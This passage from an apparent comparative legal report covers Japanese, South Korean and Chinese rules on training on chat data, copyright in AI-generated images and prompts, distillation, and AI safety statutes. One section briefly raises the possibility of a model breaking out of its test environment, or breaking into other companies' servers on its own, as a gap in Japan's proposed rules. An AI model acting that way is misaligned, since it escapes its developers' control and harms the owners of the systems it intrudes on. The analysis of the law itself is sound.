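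In South Korea the operator collected the conversations to answer questions, so training on the originals normally requires separate consent. From March 2027 the operator can apply to PIPC instead. Conversations fit the first condition well, because removing every personal detail can make them meaningless. The third condition is harder to meet. BKL advises applicants to show a social benefit, such as better security or user protection, rather than rely on business efficiency. An operator that wants to detect users at risk of suicide has a good case, but one that wants a more engaging chatbot probably does not.

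In China, an operator needs a user's consent to train on her conversations, and separate consent to use sensitive details such as her depression. If she mentions her brother, the operator's terms of service cannot supply his consent. The security standard for generative AI also expects the operator to offer a way to turn off training on users' conversations, no more than four clicks from the main screen. An operator that trains in China can use the conversations of users who agreed. If it has two million users and wants to send their data to Tokyo for training, it exceeds the threshold for a security assessment.

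| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own users' chats | No consent needed if the operator announced the purpose at the start | Separate consent, or PIPC approval from 9 March 2027 | Consent, plus a way to opt out |
| Giving the chats to another company | Consent now; exempt for statistical creation by July 2028 | Consent or another legal basis; the new approval does not cover it | Separate consent |
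| Sending the chats abroad for training | Consent, or a recipient with equivalent protection | Consent or another legal basis; PIPC can lift some limits for an approved project | Normally separate consent, plus a security assessment at this size |
| Largest financial penalty | What the company received for the violation | 10% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

An American operator serving Japanese and Korean users from Virginia would face the same questions. Japan's act expressly covers such an operator. South Korea's has no explicit provision on foreign companies, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), but the PIPC applied it to DeepSeek. The simplest course for the operator is to ask every user for clear permission and train only on the conversations of those who agree, though other people mentioned in those conversations would still not have given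 permission.

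## Who owns what an AI system produces

Copyright and privacy law limit what a developer can put into a model. Copyright law also determines who owns the output, such as a picture or song that a user gets from a prompt. If one country gave much stronger rights in that output than its neighbours, developers might have a reason to go there besides the rules on copying.

In Japan, China and South Korea, copyright protects the creative work of people, so a model cannot be an author, and output that no person shaped has no copyright. The countries differ on how much a user has to contribute to own the copyright and how she has to prove her contribution.

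### A portrait in four attempts

The leading Chinese ruling is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). In February 2023 a user surnamed Li set out to make a photographic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li downloaded Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model, along with a version tuned for Asian faces and a LoRA add-on for traditional Chinese dress. Li's prompt described the subject, the light and the look of the film in phrases such as "golden hour" and "film grain". Li also entered a much longer list of things to avoid, such as bad hands and watermarks, which came almost entirely from a forum post.

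Li made four pictures. After the first, Li lowered the add-on's weight, then changed the seed (a number that fixes the model's random starting point), and finally added a few phrases, including "shy", "cool pose" and "masterpiece". Li posted the fourth picture on the social network Xiaohongshu and labelled it as AI work. Within a week, a blogger surnamed Liu used the picture without its watermark to illustrate a poem. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

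The judges acknowledged that the model had drawn almost all the lines and colours. But Li had designed the figure through the prompts, arranged the composition through the settings, and revised the result until it was right, and they thought this showed enough personal choice for an original work. They compared the model to a camera, which produces much of the image while the photographer still holds the copyright. They rejected a comparison with a painter who follows a client's instructions, and who normally counts as the author, because a painter, unlike a model, has a will of her own and adds her own judgment.

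By the same reasoning, the court found that Li held the copyright. Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors, so the model could not be one. Its designers had made a tool but had not planned this picture, and their licence claimed no rights in what users generated. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), according to CIPToday's *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023). The judgment has since taken effect, as Lim and Zhao (2025) note in *China's First AI-Generated Picture Copyright Infringement Case*.

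Li's contribution was fairly thin, with three rounds of changes and mostly stock phrases. The judges said that each case depends on its facts, and that specific and unusual requests count for more. But Zhu Ge, one of the three judges, said protection was also meant to encourage people to create with new tools, according to SCMP's *Why a Chinese court’s landmark decision*. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) cites earlier decisions, from 2019 and 2020, in which courts in Shenzhen and Beijing accepted that copyright could protect texts written with AI.

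### Why Chinese users need records

A user surnamed Lin won on similar grounds in Changshu, a city in Jiangsu province. Lin had used Midjourney, an American image service whose terms give users the rights in their pictures. According to the National Law Review, the judges had the account opened in court and checked how the picture had changed from one version to the next. Lin had revised the prompts and then edited the picture in separate software, so the court held that the two defendants had infringed Lin's copyright by putting the picture online.

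The next claimant lost her case. She had asked Midjourney for a children's chair with a jelly texture in the shape of a pink butterfly, and posted three of the resulting images with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. A company approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then generated similar designs from her prompts, modified them several times, and sold chairs based on them.

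*A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains why the court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, dismissed her claim for 200,000 yuan in March 2025. She had taken the model's first results without changing them. When she entered almost the same prompts again, she got visibly different chairs, and the judges concluded that she had not controlled the originals. A higher court in Suzhou rejected her appeal.

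In the third dispute, a creator surnamed Zhou sued a Beijing company for using a picture of a crystal cat pendant in its promotions. Zhou had no record of making the picture and offered the court a re-creation from the same software. The Beijing Internet Court found that this did not show the original prompts, because Zhou had only asked the software to describe the finished picture in words. Zhou lost both there and on appeal, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, selections and edits.

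The demand for records makes sense, because otherwise anyone could claim weeks of work on a picture that took one sentence. The Zhangjiagang judges were less convincing when they relied on whether the user could repeat the result. A street photographer owns a picture even though she could not take it again. Li could re-create the portrait because Stable Diffusion lets users set the seed as well as the prompts. Whether a user can repeat a picture therefore depends a good deal on the software, and is weak evidence of the user's creativity.

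Users who can't protect an AI-generated picture might try to protect the prompt instead. An art company in Shanghai sued over six Midjourney prompts that combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. The defendants had entered the same prompts and used the very similar images on social media and in publications. They argued, among other things, that Midjourney's terms let anyone remix prompts, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026).

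On 6 November 2025 the court dismissed the whole claim. According to *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가* (2026) by the Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (정호선), the court found that the prompts were unconnected lists of conventional elements and that their directions were too abstract to count as expression. The judges left open the possibility that copyright could protect a prompt with a narrative or an unusual use of language. Shanghai's High People's Court has since included the case among its typical intellectual property disputes, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*, which suggests that the High Court approves of the result.

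Owners of longer works have done better. A company in Wuhan made a 47-episode short drama with AI help in early 2026, and within a day of its release another company copied the whole series, changed the title and added advertisements. The court ruled for the makers, according to the broadcaster 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). In Guangzhou, two people received suspended eight-month prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-made dramas. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that the court there counted the makers' scripts, plot outlines and prompts as original expression. This is consistent with the Shanghai case, since a script is a piece of writing regardless of who or what turns it into pictures.

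### Chinese objections to the camera comparison

Ran and colleagues place China between English and American law. English law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work. The U.S. Copyright Office refuses protection when the user lacked sufficient control over the expression. Chinese courts look for personal choices but do not require the user to determine every element. Under these standards, the U.S. office might well refuse to register Li's portrait.

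Several Chinese scholars would deny copyright to AI output, or at least make the test for it stricter. Zhang Jinping (张金平), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), objects that a camera mechanically records what the photographer has in view, while a model converts words into a picture in its own way. He would require a definite image in the author's mind, enough control that this image caused the result, and records of the process.

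Wan Yong and Li Yalan (万勇, 李亚兰) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026) that copyright law should not give the AI industry extra incentives, and that even an elaborate prompt may not determine the output. 曹 (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, would protect only collections that people make by selecting and arranging outputs, and would let others use these collections under a statutory licence.

These objections have not prevailed in the lower courts, but they may explain why the Supreme People's Court left the matter out of its September 2026 Opinions. A judge persuaded by them could still decide a case like Li's the other way.

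### What counts as a contribution in Japan

In Japan the main guidance is again the General Understanding of March 2024. A user owns the output if she used the AI as a tool, with an intention to create and a creative contribution of her own. Japan Copyright Office slides describe how the subcommittee would weigh that contribution:

- Detailed instructions count if they specify the expression itself. A long prompt that only conveys an idea does not.
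- A large number of attempts means nothing by itself. Checking each result and correcting the instructions may count.
- Picking one output from many is not normally enough, though some selections may involve creative choices.
- Copyright generally covers what a person adds or corrects afterwards, if the change is creative.

The result of an instruction such as "Draw a cat" is not protected by copyright, and anyone may use it. Japan also has no equivalent of the English rule on computer-generated works, according to Chambers. If several people work creatively on the prompts and the editing, they may own the result jointly, and in principle none of them can license it without the others' consent. The exact point at which copyright arises is unsettled.

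A criminal case in Japan may help settle who owns an AI-generated image. Police in Chiba prefecture accused a 27-year-old man of using someone else's AI image on the cover of a book he was selling. The image's creator told the Yomiuri Shimbun that he had used more than 20,000 prompts. Currier, a copyright blogger relaying the newspaper's report, writes that the police concluded the creator had been sufficiently involved in making the image and sent the case to prosecutors.

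On the subcommittee's approach, entering the same vague prompt 20,000 times would not earn copyright. Protection depends on whether the creator looked at the results and steered the picture with each correction. Referral to prosecutors is an early stage and does not mean a court has found that copyright exists.

### What South Korea registers

South Korea has approached the question mostly through registration. Its registry registers only the part of an AI-assisted work that a person created, and excludes work that AI generated without creative human involvement. Copyright arises without registration, but registering helps in court because judges presume that the registered person is the author.

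Applicants do not currently have to disclose that they used AI, so the registry may not know which part to exclude. On 12 November 2026 Park Hyun-seong, head of the culture ministry's copyright policy division, said at a forum in Seoul that the government would change this, according to ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록* (2026). The ministry plans to amend the decree and rules under the Copyright Act so that applicants specify whether they used AI and for which parts. It also plans a new edition of its registration guide with real examples, and aims to finish this work around the end of the year or early in 2027.

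AI-assisted songs on the Korean charts show why the ministry is interested. In October 2026 "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by Meomuru, reached third place on the streaming service Melon's chart. Meomuru wrote the lyrics and directed the production, and the AI music program Suno supplied the voice. Lee (2026) reports in *AI-assisted song climbs Korean charts as copyright rules struggle to keep pace* that on another charting song, by Joseon Hiphop, a person provided the concept and lyrics while AI composed the music and sang.

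Under the registry's approach, Joseon Hiphop's lyrics qualify but the AI's melody does not, so someone could in principle set new words to the tune without paying. An applicant who didn't mention the AI could register the melody as well. Requiring disclosure would make that harder, although the registry would still have to rely on the applicant's account of who did what. The forum's Chinese speaker, law professor Chen Shaoling, similarly argued that courts in her country should be cautious where a user has only revised prompts or picked a result, but saw a case for protecting someone who selects and arranges AI-made video scenes into a new work.

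### One book cover in three countries

Suppose the Seoul novelist makes the cover for her next book herself. She asks an image model for a harbour at night with a woman standing on the quay, and revises the prompt forty times in response to the results. She then repaints the woman's face and coat by hand. After publication, a shop sells posters of the whole cover, a café prints only the harbour on its menus, and a rival publisher finds her final prompt and uses it to generate its own harbour.

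| What the copier took | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cover | Infringes, at least for the repainted woman | Infringes for the repainted woman | Infringes if she can prove how she made it |
| The harbour alone | Depends on how far her prompts fixed its expression | Probably free to use | Probably infringes if she has records |
| The prompt | Infringes only if the prompt itself is creative writing | No known ruling | Probably free to use, unless it resembles a story |

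In Japan, her forty revisions of the harbour support her claim to copyright because she checked and corrected each result, but only if she told the model in some detail what to draw. "Make it moodier" would not be enough, because it is only an idea. The South Korean registry would leave the harbour out of the registration. A Korean court could still protect it, since registration does not decide what copyright covers.

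Her position is strongest in China, provided she can open the account and show the forty versions. If she has deleted them, she is in much the same position as Zhou, except that she may still be able to use the editing file to prove her work on the woman. The company behind the image model does not own the cover in any of the three countries unless she agreed to give it the rights.

### AI as an inventor

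The answer is simpler in patent law, largely because one applicant, Stephen Thaler, tried to name his AI system DABUS as an inventor in patent applications around the world. The Seoul High Court ruled against him in 2024, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did so on 30 January 2025. China's patent office also accepts only people as inventors. Its guidelines for applicants, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), treat inventions that people make with AI's help separately from those that AI generates.

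A company can still patent what it discovers with AI, as long as a person contributed enough. Chambers suggests that in Japan this contribution could be defining the technical problem, preparing the data so that the correlations emerge, or checking that the AI's answer works in practice. Japanese applicants don't have to mention the AI.

### Does the training site affect ownership?

These differences would give a developer little reason to train in one country rather than another. Copyright is territorial, so the extent of protection depends on the law of the country where the owner claims it. That is Chinese law if the poster shop is in Beijing and Japanese law if it is in Tokyo. In Japan, according to Chambers, the law of the place of use governs an injunction and the law of the place where the harm occurred governs damages. None of these rules depends on where the developer trained the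 image model.

In the Chinese cases, the courts did not decide ownership by where the model was trained. The judges in *Li v. Liu* described how Stable Diffusion learned from pictures and captions, but attached no importance to the location. Lin and the chair designer both relied on pictures from the same American service, but Lin won and the designer lost because of what each had done.

Copyright in AI output also usually benefits the customer rather than the developer, because in all three countries any copyright goes to the person who made the creative choices. A developer could gain indirectly, because film studios will pay more for a tool if they can own the films they make with it. But a studio in Seoul that sells its drama in China can claim Chinese protection there, whichever model it used. If Judge Zhu's incentive works, it encourages people to make and sell AI-assisted work for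 the Chinese market, but it doesn't give developers a reason to train models in China.

**First ownership.** Countries disagree on which law decides who first owned a work. China applies the law of the place where the owner claims protection to this question too. American courts may apply foreign law. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a federal appeals court used Russian law to decide who owned articles that a New York newspaper had copied, and American law to decide whether the copying infringed.

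If a Korean designer sued in New York over a cover she made at work in Seoul, the court might apply Korean law to decide whether she or her employer owned it. That choice of law depends on where people made or first published the work, or on their nationality. It doesn't depend on where the AI model was trained, which happened earlier and usually somewhere else.

The English rule comes closest to an exception, because a developer could argue that it made the necessary arrangements for an output. But that argument would depend on what the developer did for that output, and having trained the model in London would not strengthen it.

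**The model itself.** A model's weights are also machine-produced and, according to Chambers, ordinarily lack the creativity that Japanese copyright requires. A developer can protect them in Japan as a trade secret if it keeps them secret. If it supplies them to selected customers behind technical controls, they may qualify as "shared data with limited access", another category in Japanese law. These rights are worth more to a frontier developer than copyright in a portrait. They protect against someone taking or misusing the weights, which can happen wherever there is a copy. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy.

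### Training on another model's outputs

Ownership of outputs affects training more directly when the outputs become training data. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If nobody owns those answers, copyright does not stop the practice, so weak rights in outputs help developers who want to copy a rival.

The three countries differ less on distillation data than the portrait cases might suggest. A developer usually collects this data by sending huge numbers of automated questions to a stronger model, and no person shapes the individual answers. The answers would probably have no copyright in any of the three countries, so the developer gains no copyright advantage by choosing one over another.

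Chinese courts may protect AI pictures that people have worked on, such as Li's, as they protect photographs. A developer in Beijing that scrapes Xiaohongshu for AI art would be copying such works. In Tokyo, Japan's training exception, Article 30-4, would normally allow that copying, whether the pictures were AI art or photographs. Tokyo's advantage comes from this exception, since the Chinese ownership rule only adds some owners to the many whose permission a developer in Beijing might already need.

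Companies mostly rely on contracts to stop distillation. The large American developers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and those terms still bind a customer that moves its servers to another country. Contracts can also change who benefits from an output. Ran and colleagues describe user agreements under which the provider keeps the rights, or gives them to the user but retains a broad licence. With such a licence, a provider could train on its customers' pictures even where Chinese law makes the customers the owners.

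Japanese law protects databases only if they are creative, while South Korea also gives producers a right in databases they invested substantially in. A seller of a million machine-written maths problems would therefore have a better claim against someone who copied the set in Seoul than in Tokyo. The Berne Convention does not guarantee the Korean right to foreigners, so a foreign seller's claim may depend on whether another treaty covers it. That might be a reason to own the data through a Korean company, which could still have it generated or train on it anywhere.

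## The AI statutes of Japan, South Korea and China

Besides general copyright and privacy law, Japan, South Korea and China have rules written specifically for AI companies, on matters such as testing models, reporting accidents and labelling outputs. For a developer choosing where to train, what triggers a duty matters more than how strict it is, because a developer can avoid duties triggered by training if it trains elsewhere, but can avoid duties triggered by serving a country's market only by giup its customers there.

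Most of the duties below are market-access rules, with some exceptions in South Korea and China.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's Diet enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act mostly organises the government's work on AI. It set up an AI strategy headquarters of all the cabinet ministers under the prime minister and requires it to write a national AI plan. Only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is in substance about companies, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under that article, companies that use AI in their business are expected to cooperate with national and local policy. Nothing in the Act carries a penalty.

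The government's main tool is Article 16, which lets it gather information on how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed somebody's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) described this as a power to require cooperation with investigations. A company that refuses is not fined, though its reputation may suffer. Tuoi Tre News reported that the government could publicly name malicious businesses when people use AI for crime.

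Voluntary guidelines fill in some of the detail, including a set that the strategy headquarters adopted under Article 13 of the Act in December 2025. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that this set imposes no mandatory standards but covers overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, so its reach depends on where people use the service.

By autumn 2026 some government advisers doubted that Article 16 was enough. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises the minutes of a Cabinet Office working group that first met on 28 October. One member thought the voluntary approach worked in some places and not in others. Another said that Article 16 is written for cases where somebody's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask questions when there is only a risk of harm. A third said that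 the laws for particular industries regulate AI close to the point of use, so nothing governs the development and testing of the model.

Three weeks later the working group disclosed that the government had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) notes that the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so we cannot tell whether a frontier developer was involved. But the disclosure is the best evidence against the 2025 Act, because Article 16's only purpose was to gather information.

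### The amendment outlined in November 2026

After that first meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would revise its AI law and related rules. Two days later the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and on 18 November it circulated an outline. The strategy panel above the group outlined a draft bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government has yet to submit the bill to the Diet, so it could still change.

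The working group proposed binding law only for AI systems that exceed a certain performance level and pose specified risks. Those risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover all other cases.

The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. People who only use it would be exempt. Companies that build another firm's model into their own product would probably be exempt too, because the working group thought the upstream provider was better placed to make the model safe. The group also wants to exclude specialised services that pose little risk by design.

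It has not decided how to measure performance. Members looked at the computing thresholds used in Europe and California. One objected that the compute needed for a given ability will fall, so the law should also measure what a model can do. That objection is sound, but companies would find a capability test harder to apply to themselves before launch, and other members worried that companies unsure whether the law covered them would hold back.

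Covered companies would have to take safety measures and report serious harm to the government. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Kyodo, gives two examples of safety measures, which are making an AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or making biological weapons, and preventing it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own. The government could also demand information, and the AI Safety Institute, the state body that evaluates advanced models, would get a larger role.

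**What happens to a company that doesn't.** The working group rejected direct penalties for how a company develops or uses AI, and proposed "indirect" ones instead. If officials think a company's safeguards are inadequate, they proceed in stages:

1. The government recommends improvements.
2. If the company ignores the recommendation, the government orders them.
3. If the company disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

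Refusing to report is a separate offence, so a company could also face a penalty for hiding an accident or ignoring a demand for information. 日本時事新聞's summary of the outline is inconsistent on whether ignoring a recommendation would be enough for a penalty. In Kyodo's account, an order would come between the recommendation and the penalty.

If a chatbot helped somebody shut down a hospital's computers because its developer did little to prevent misuse, the developer would owe no penalty under the outline for the weak safeguards. It would have to report the attack, accept scrutiny and fix what the government ordered it to fix. A company that complied promptly each time would never pay a penalty, however careless it had been beforehand. Still, the design suits the problem the government documented, which was companies refusing to answer. Officials also would not have to prove what adequate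 safety was before the attack, when nobody had agreed on a standard.

The size of the penalty is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, up to a year in prison for individuals, on-site inspections and public naming of companies that do not comply. Faisal expects the bill in the 2027 Diet session. The outline of 18 November gave no amount, and neither do the Jiji and Kyodo accounts of the later draft. Faisal's article also says China was fast-tracking a full AI law that month, but an official had announced only a plan to speed up the drafting. The 100 million yen figure is plausible but needs confirmation from the bill itself.

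The working group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. It also limited the rules to services that could cause serious harm in Japan. Because the test depends on use and harm in Japan, OpenAI could not avoid the duties by training in Virginia, and a company that trained in Tokyo for American customers only would apparently have none. Members asked how Japan would enforce the rules against foreign companies, since without enforcement only domestic ones would have to comply. Reports of the draft bill do not mention a power to block a foreign service that ignores an order.

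The focus on services leaves a gap, because a model can break out of a test environment months before its developer offers it to anyone. If the developer already runs a large chatbot in Japan, the government could probably demand a report. A laboratory in Tokyo with no public product might fall outside the scheme, even though one member had said that no law governs the stage before release. The working group's first draft left open how to treat research, development and service provision, so the final bill may still address this gap.

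### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes binding duties. Choi, Ko and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, call it the world's second comprehensive AI law after the European Union's AI Act. The National Assembly left many technical details to decrees, which the science ministry wrote during 2025.

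The Act covers companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that use somebody else's AI to offer a product or service. A film studio that makes a scene with a video model is only a user, so it has no duties under the Act. The science ministry enforces the Act and can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

| Company | Main duty | Can the ministry fine a breach directly? |
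|---|---|---|
| Provides a generative or high-impact AI service | Tell users beforehand that it runs on AI | Yes |
| Provides generative AI | Label the output as AI-made | No, only for disobeying an order |
| Provides high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, keep a person in charge, keep records | No, only for disobeying an order |
| Provides a system above the compute threshold | Assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor accidents, send the ministry the results | No, only for disobeying an order |
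| Has no office in South Korea and is above a size threshold | Appoint a domestic representative | Yes |

"High-impact" AI is AI used in fields where a mistake can seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights, such as medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and drinking water. A frontier model isn't high-impact merely because it is powerful. The duty tied to computing power is the one that concerns frontier developers.

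That threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, but 100,000 such chips would need less than twelve days. Under the decree, the ministry also considers how advanced the system is and how widely and seriously it could affect people's lives and rights.

The Act counts cumulative training compute regardless of where the chips are, so a developer would not lower its total by doing half the run in Seoul and half in Virginia.

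**The domestic representative.** A foreign company needs a representative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in that year.
- It averaged at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year.

The first condition alone, about $700 million in revenue, covers the largest American developers. The representative sends the ministry the results of the safety work and deals with the ministry on high-impact systems. If the representative breaks the Act while doing this, the law treats the company as the offender. Korean officials therefore have someone in Korea to question, which Japan's government lacked when companies didn't cooperate.

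The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will advise companies rather than fine them, so the first fines could come no earlier than late January 2027. The fine for disobeying an order is far too small to influence a company that spends billions on a training run. A large developer would more likely comply to keep selling to the Korean government and Korean companies, and to avoid the ministry naming it as an offender.

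South Korea's safety duty therefore works much like the Japanese proposal, although South Korea passed it first and presents it as part of a comprehensive law. Under both, a company that neglects safety can be penalized only after it disobeys an order. The Japanese draft is stricter in one respect, since it would also require companies to report serious accidents, with a separate penalty for failing to do so. The Korean Act requires developers to set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, but contains no general duty to report each one as it happens.

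South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in South Korea, so it covers an American developer that trains in Virginia and serves users there. The Act also applies to conduct inside the country. It defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, and does not clearly require the customers to be Korean, so it may also cover a company that trains in South Korea and serves only customers abroad.

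A company that trained an above-threshold model in Seoul and sold it only in the United States might therefore still have to report its safety results to the ministry. Nobody appears to have tested this. The duty would be a small disadvantage for Seoul as a training site, involving some paperwork and a theoretical fine. The provider of the same model in Tokyo would have no such duty, even under the Japanese draft.

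### Amending before legislating

Within months, members of the Assembly were trying to amend the Act. 안 counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, several of which would add duties. One, from ten members led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the government designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act deals only in general terms with high-impact AI and has no proper system for dangerous models. They overlook the compute-based duty, but they are right that it does not let the state single out a model.

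Another bill would make companies define in advance what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may do, and manage the risk when it connects to outside systems. Others would loosen the labelling rules. One would drop the label where AI only retouched colours or filled in a background. Another, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would have the developer add a machine-readable mark and the company running the service add a visible one.

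On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for dealing with such proposals. 김 reports that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. The committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act or another existing law, or adjust the decrees, before proposing a new statute. It also prefers clarifying the existing rules for companies to giving them new duties.

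The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the Basic Act doesn't cover and which may get their own law. AI data centres might also get one if the industry needs it quickly. The committee also said it would legislate fast if misuse of AI began to endanger people's lives or basic rights in ways that existing law couldn't handle. The principles don't bind the Assembly, but they make it more likely that any new safety duty for frontier models will be an amendment to the Basic Act, and so apply to foreign companies through the representatives they already have to appoint.

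### What a chatbot needs before it can launch in China

China has no national AI statute. Instead, government agencies have issued binding rules on particular kinds of internet service. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, enforces most of these rules with other agencies.

The company first has to complete the security assessment and filing under the Interim Measures on generative AI. This applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include nearly any public chatbot. The company sends its test results to the regulator's provincial office, which passes them to the national one. Although the Chinese term means "filing", the company normally waits for the regulator to accept its documents before launching. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that builds its product on a model already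 on the list can usually use a simpler local registration.

The company next files its algorithm under rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022. Within ten working days of starting the service, it reports the algorithm's type, its purpose and how the company assessed its risks. It then displays its filing number to users. The 2022 rules were written for news feeds and shopping apps, but their definition includes algorithms that generate content. Rules from January 2023 on deepfakes and other synthetic media repeat the filing duty for these algorithms.

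Once the chatbot is running, the company has to stop it from producing illegal content, retrain it if necessary and report the problem. Since September 2025 it also has to put a visible label on the chatbot's text, pictures and sound to show that AI produced them, and a hidden label in the file's metadata to identify the company. Social media platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label and mark posts as AI-made or suspected to be, even if the person posting didn't disclose it.

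Fines for breaking the algorithm rules are modest, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The Interim Measures apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, and let the regulator suspend a service where those laws set no penalty.

Companies worry more about losing the service than about being fined. In South Korea a company can launch first and argue with the ministry later. In China the regulator can keep a company out of the market from the start, so it rarely needs to impose a large fine for companies to take it seriously. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Interim Measures let the regulator ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

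The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a frontier model in Beijing for internal use or for sale abroad does not have to file anything under them. The algorithm and labelling rules also apply to internet services and do not regulate training runs as such.

### The rules that do follow the data centre

The Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, applies to anyone who builds, operates or uses a network in China. A cluster of AI chips in a Beijing data centre is such a network, so its operator has to protect it from intrusion and keep logs, whoever the model's customers are. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and raised the maximum fine for the gravest damage, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions, from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

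The amendment also added the law's first article on AI. It commits the state to supporting basic research, training data and computing infrastructure, to improving ethical rules, and to monitoring risks more closely. The article resembles Japan's 2025 Act in that it instructs the government and gives companies no specific duties. The amended law also covers foreigners whose activities abroad endanger China's network security, and in serious cases lets the authorities freeze their assets. This would affect a foreign developer only if it did something close to a cyberattack.

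A second set of rules also depends on where the work is done. Since December 2023, trial measures on ethics in science have required certain research projects to pass an ethics committee. Some projects, including those developing algorithm models that could mobilise public opinion or steer public thinking, also need a review by outside experts. A developer might therefore need approval in Beijing for a model it never plans to release there. The company's own committee does most of the review, so the measures are unlikely to determine where anyone trains, but they are the clearest example in the three countries of a duty that begins with development.

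### A comprehensive Chinese law

A single statute may eventually replace some of this. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, told reporters that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he described two tracks, one for the general law and one for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system's life.

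He gave no date or text. In March the justice minister had promised to speed up research on AI legislation, so the November statement mostly moves the work from research toward drafting. Scholars at Zhejiang University published a proposed text in October, but it has no official status.

The phrase about every stage could matter for training because today's rules mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public. Standards for a system's whole life would also cover the choice of data and the training run, and might apply to models that nobody in China uses. If they did, China would become the first of the three countries to regulate frontier training directly. However, a short statement at a press conference is weak evidence that it will, and the current standards already cover training data without applying to companies that have no public service in China.

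### Two developers compared

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect of these triggers. The first trains a model above 10^26 FLOP in Virginia and has two million daily users in each of the three countries. Japan can currently ask it questions, and from 2027 or later might be able to order it to improve its safeguards. In South Korea it needs a domestic representative and must send the ministry its safety results. In China it must complete the filings before anyone there uses its chatbot. Training the model in Tokyo, Seoul or Beijing instead would not remove any of these duties. With an office in Seoul, the company would no longer need a representative, but the ministry could question the office instead.

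The second company trains the same model in Asia and sells it only to Americans. In Tokyo it would have no enforceable duties to the Japanese government under either the current Act or the November outline. In Seoul it might have to give the ministry a safety report. In Beijing it would have to secure its data centre and might have to put the project through an ethics review. The AI statutes give this company a slight reason to prefer Tokyo, where Article 30-4 already permits most of its copying. The second company is much rarer than the first, however, because few frontier developers would turn away every customer in the country where they train.

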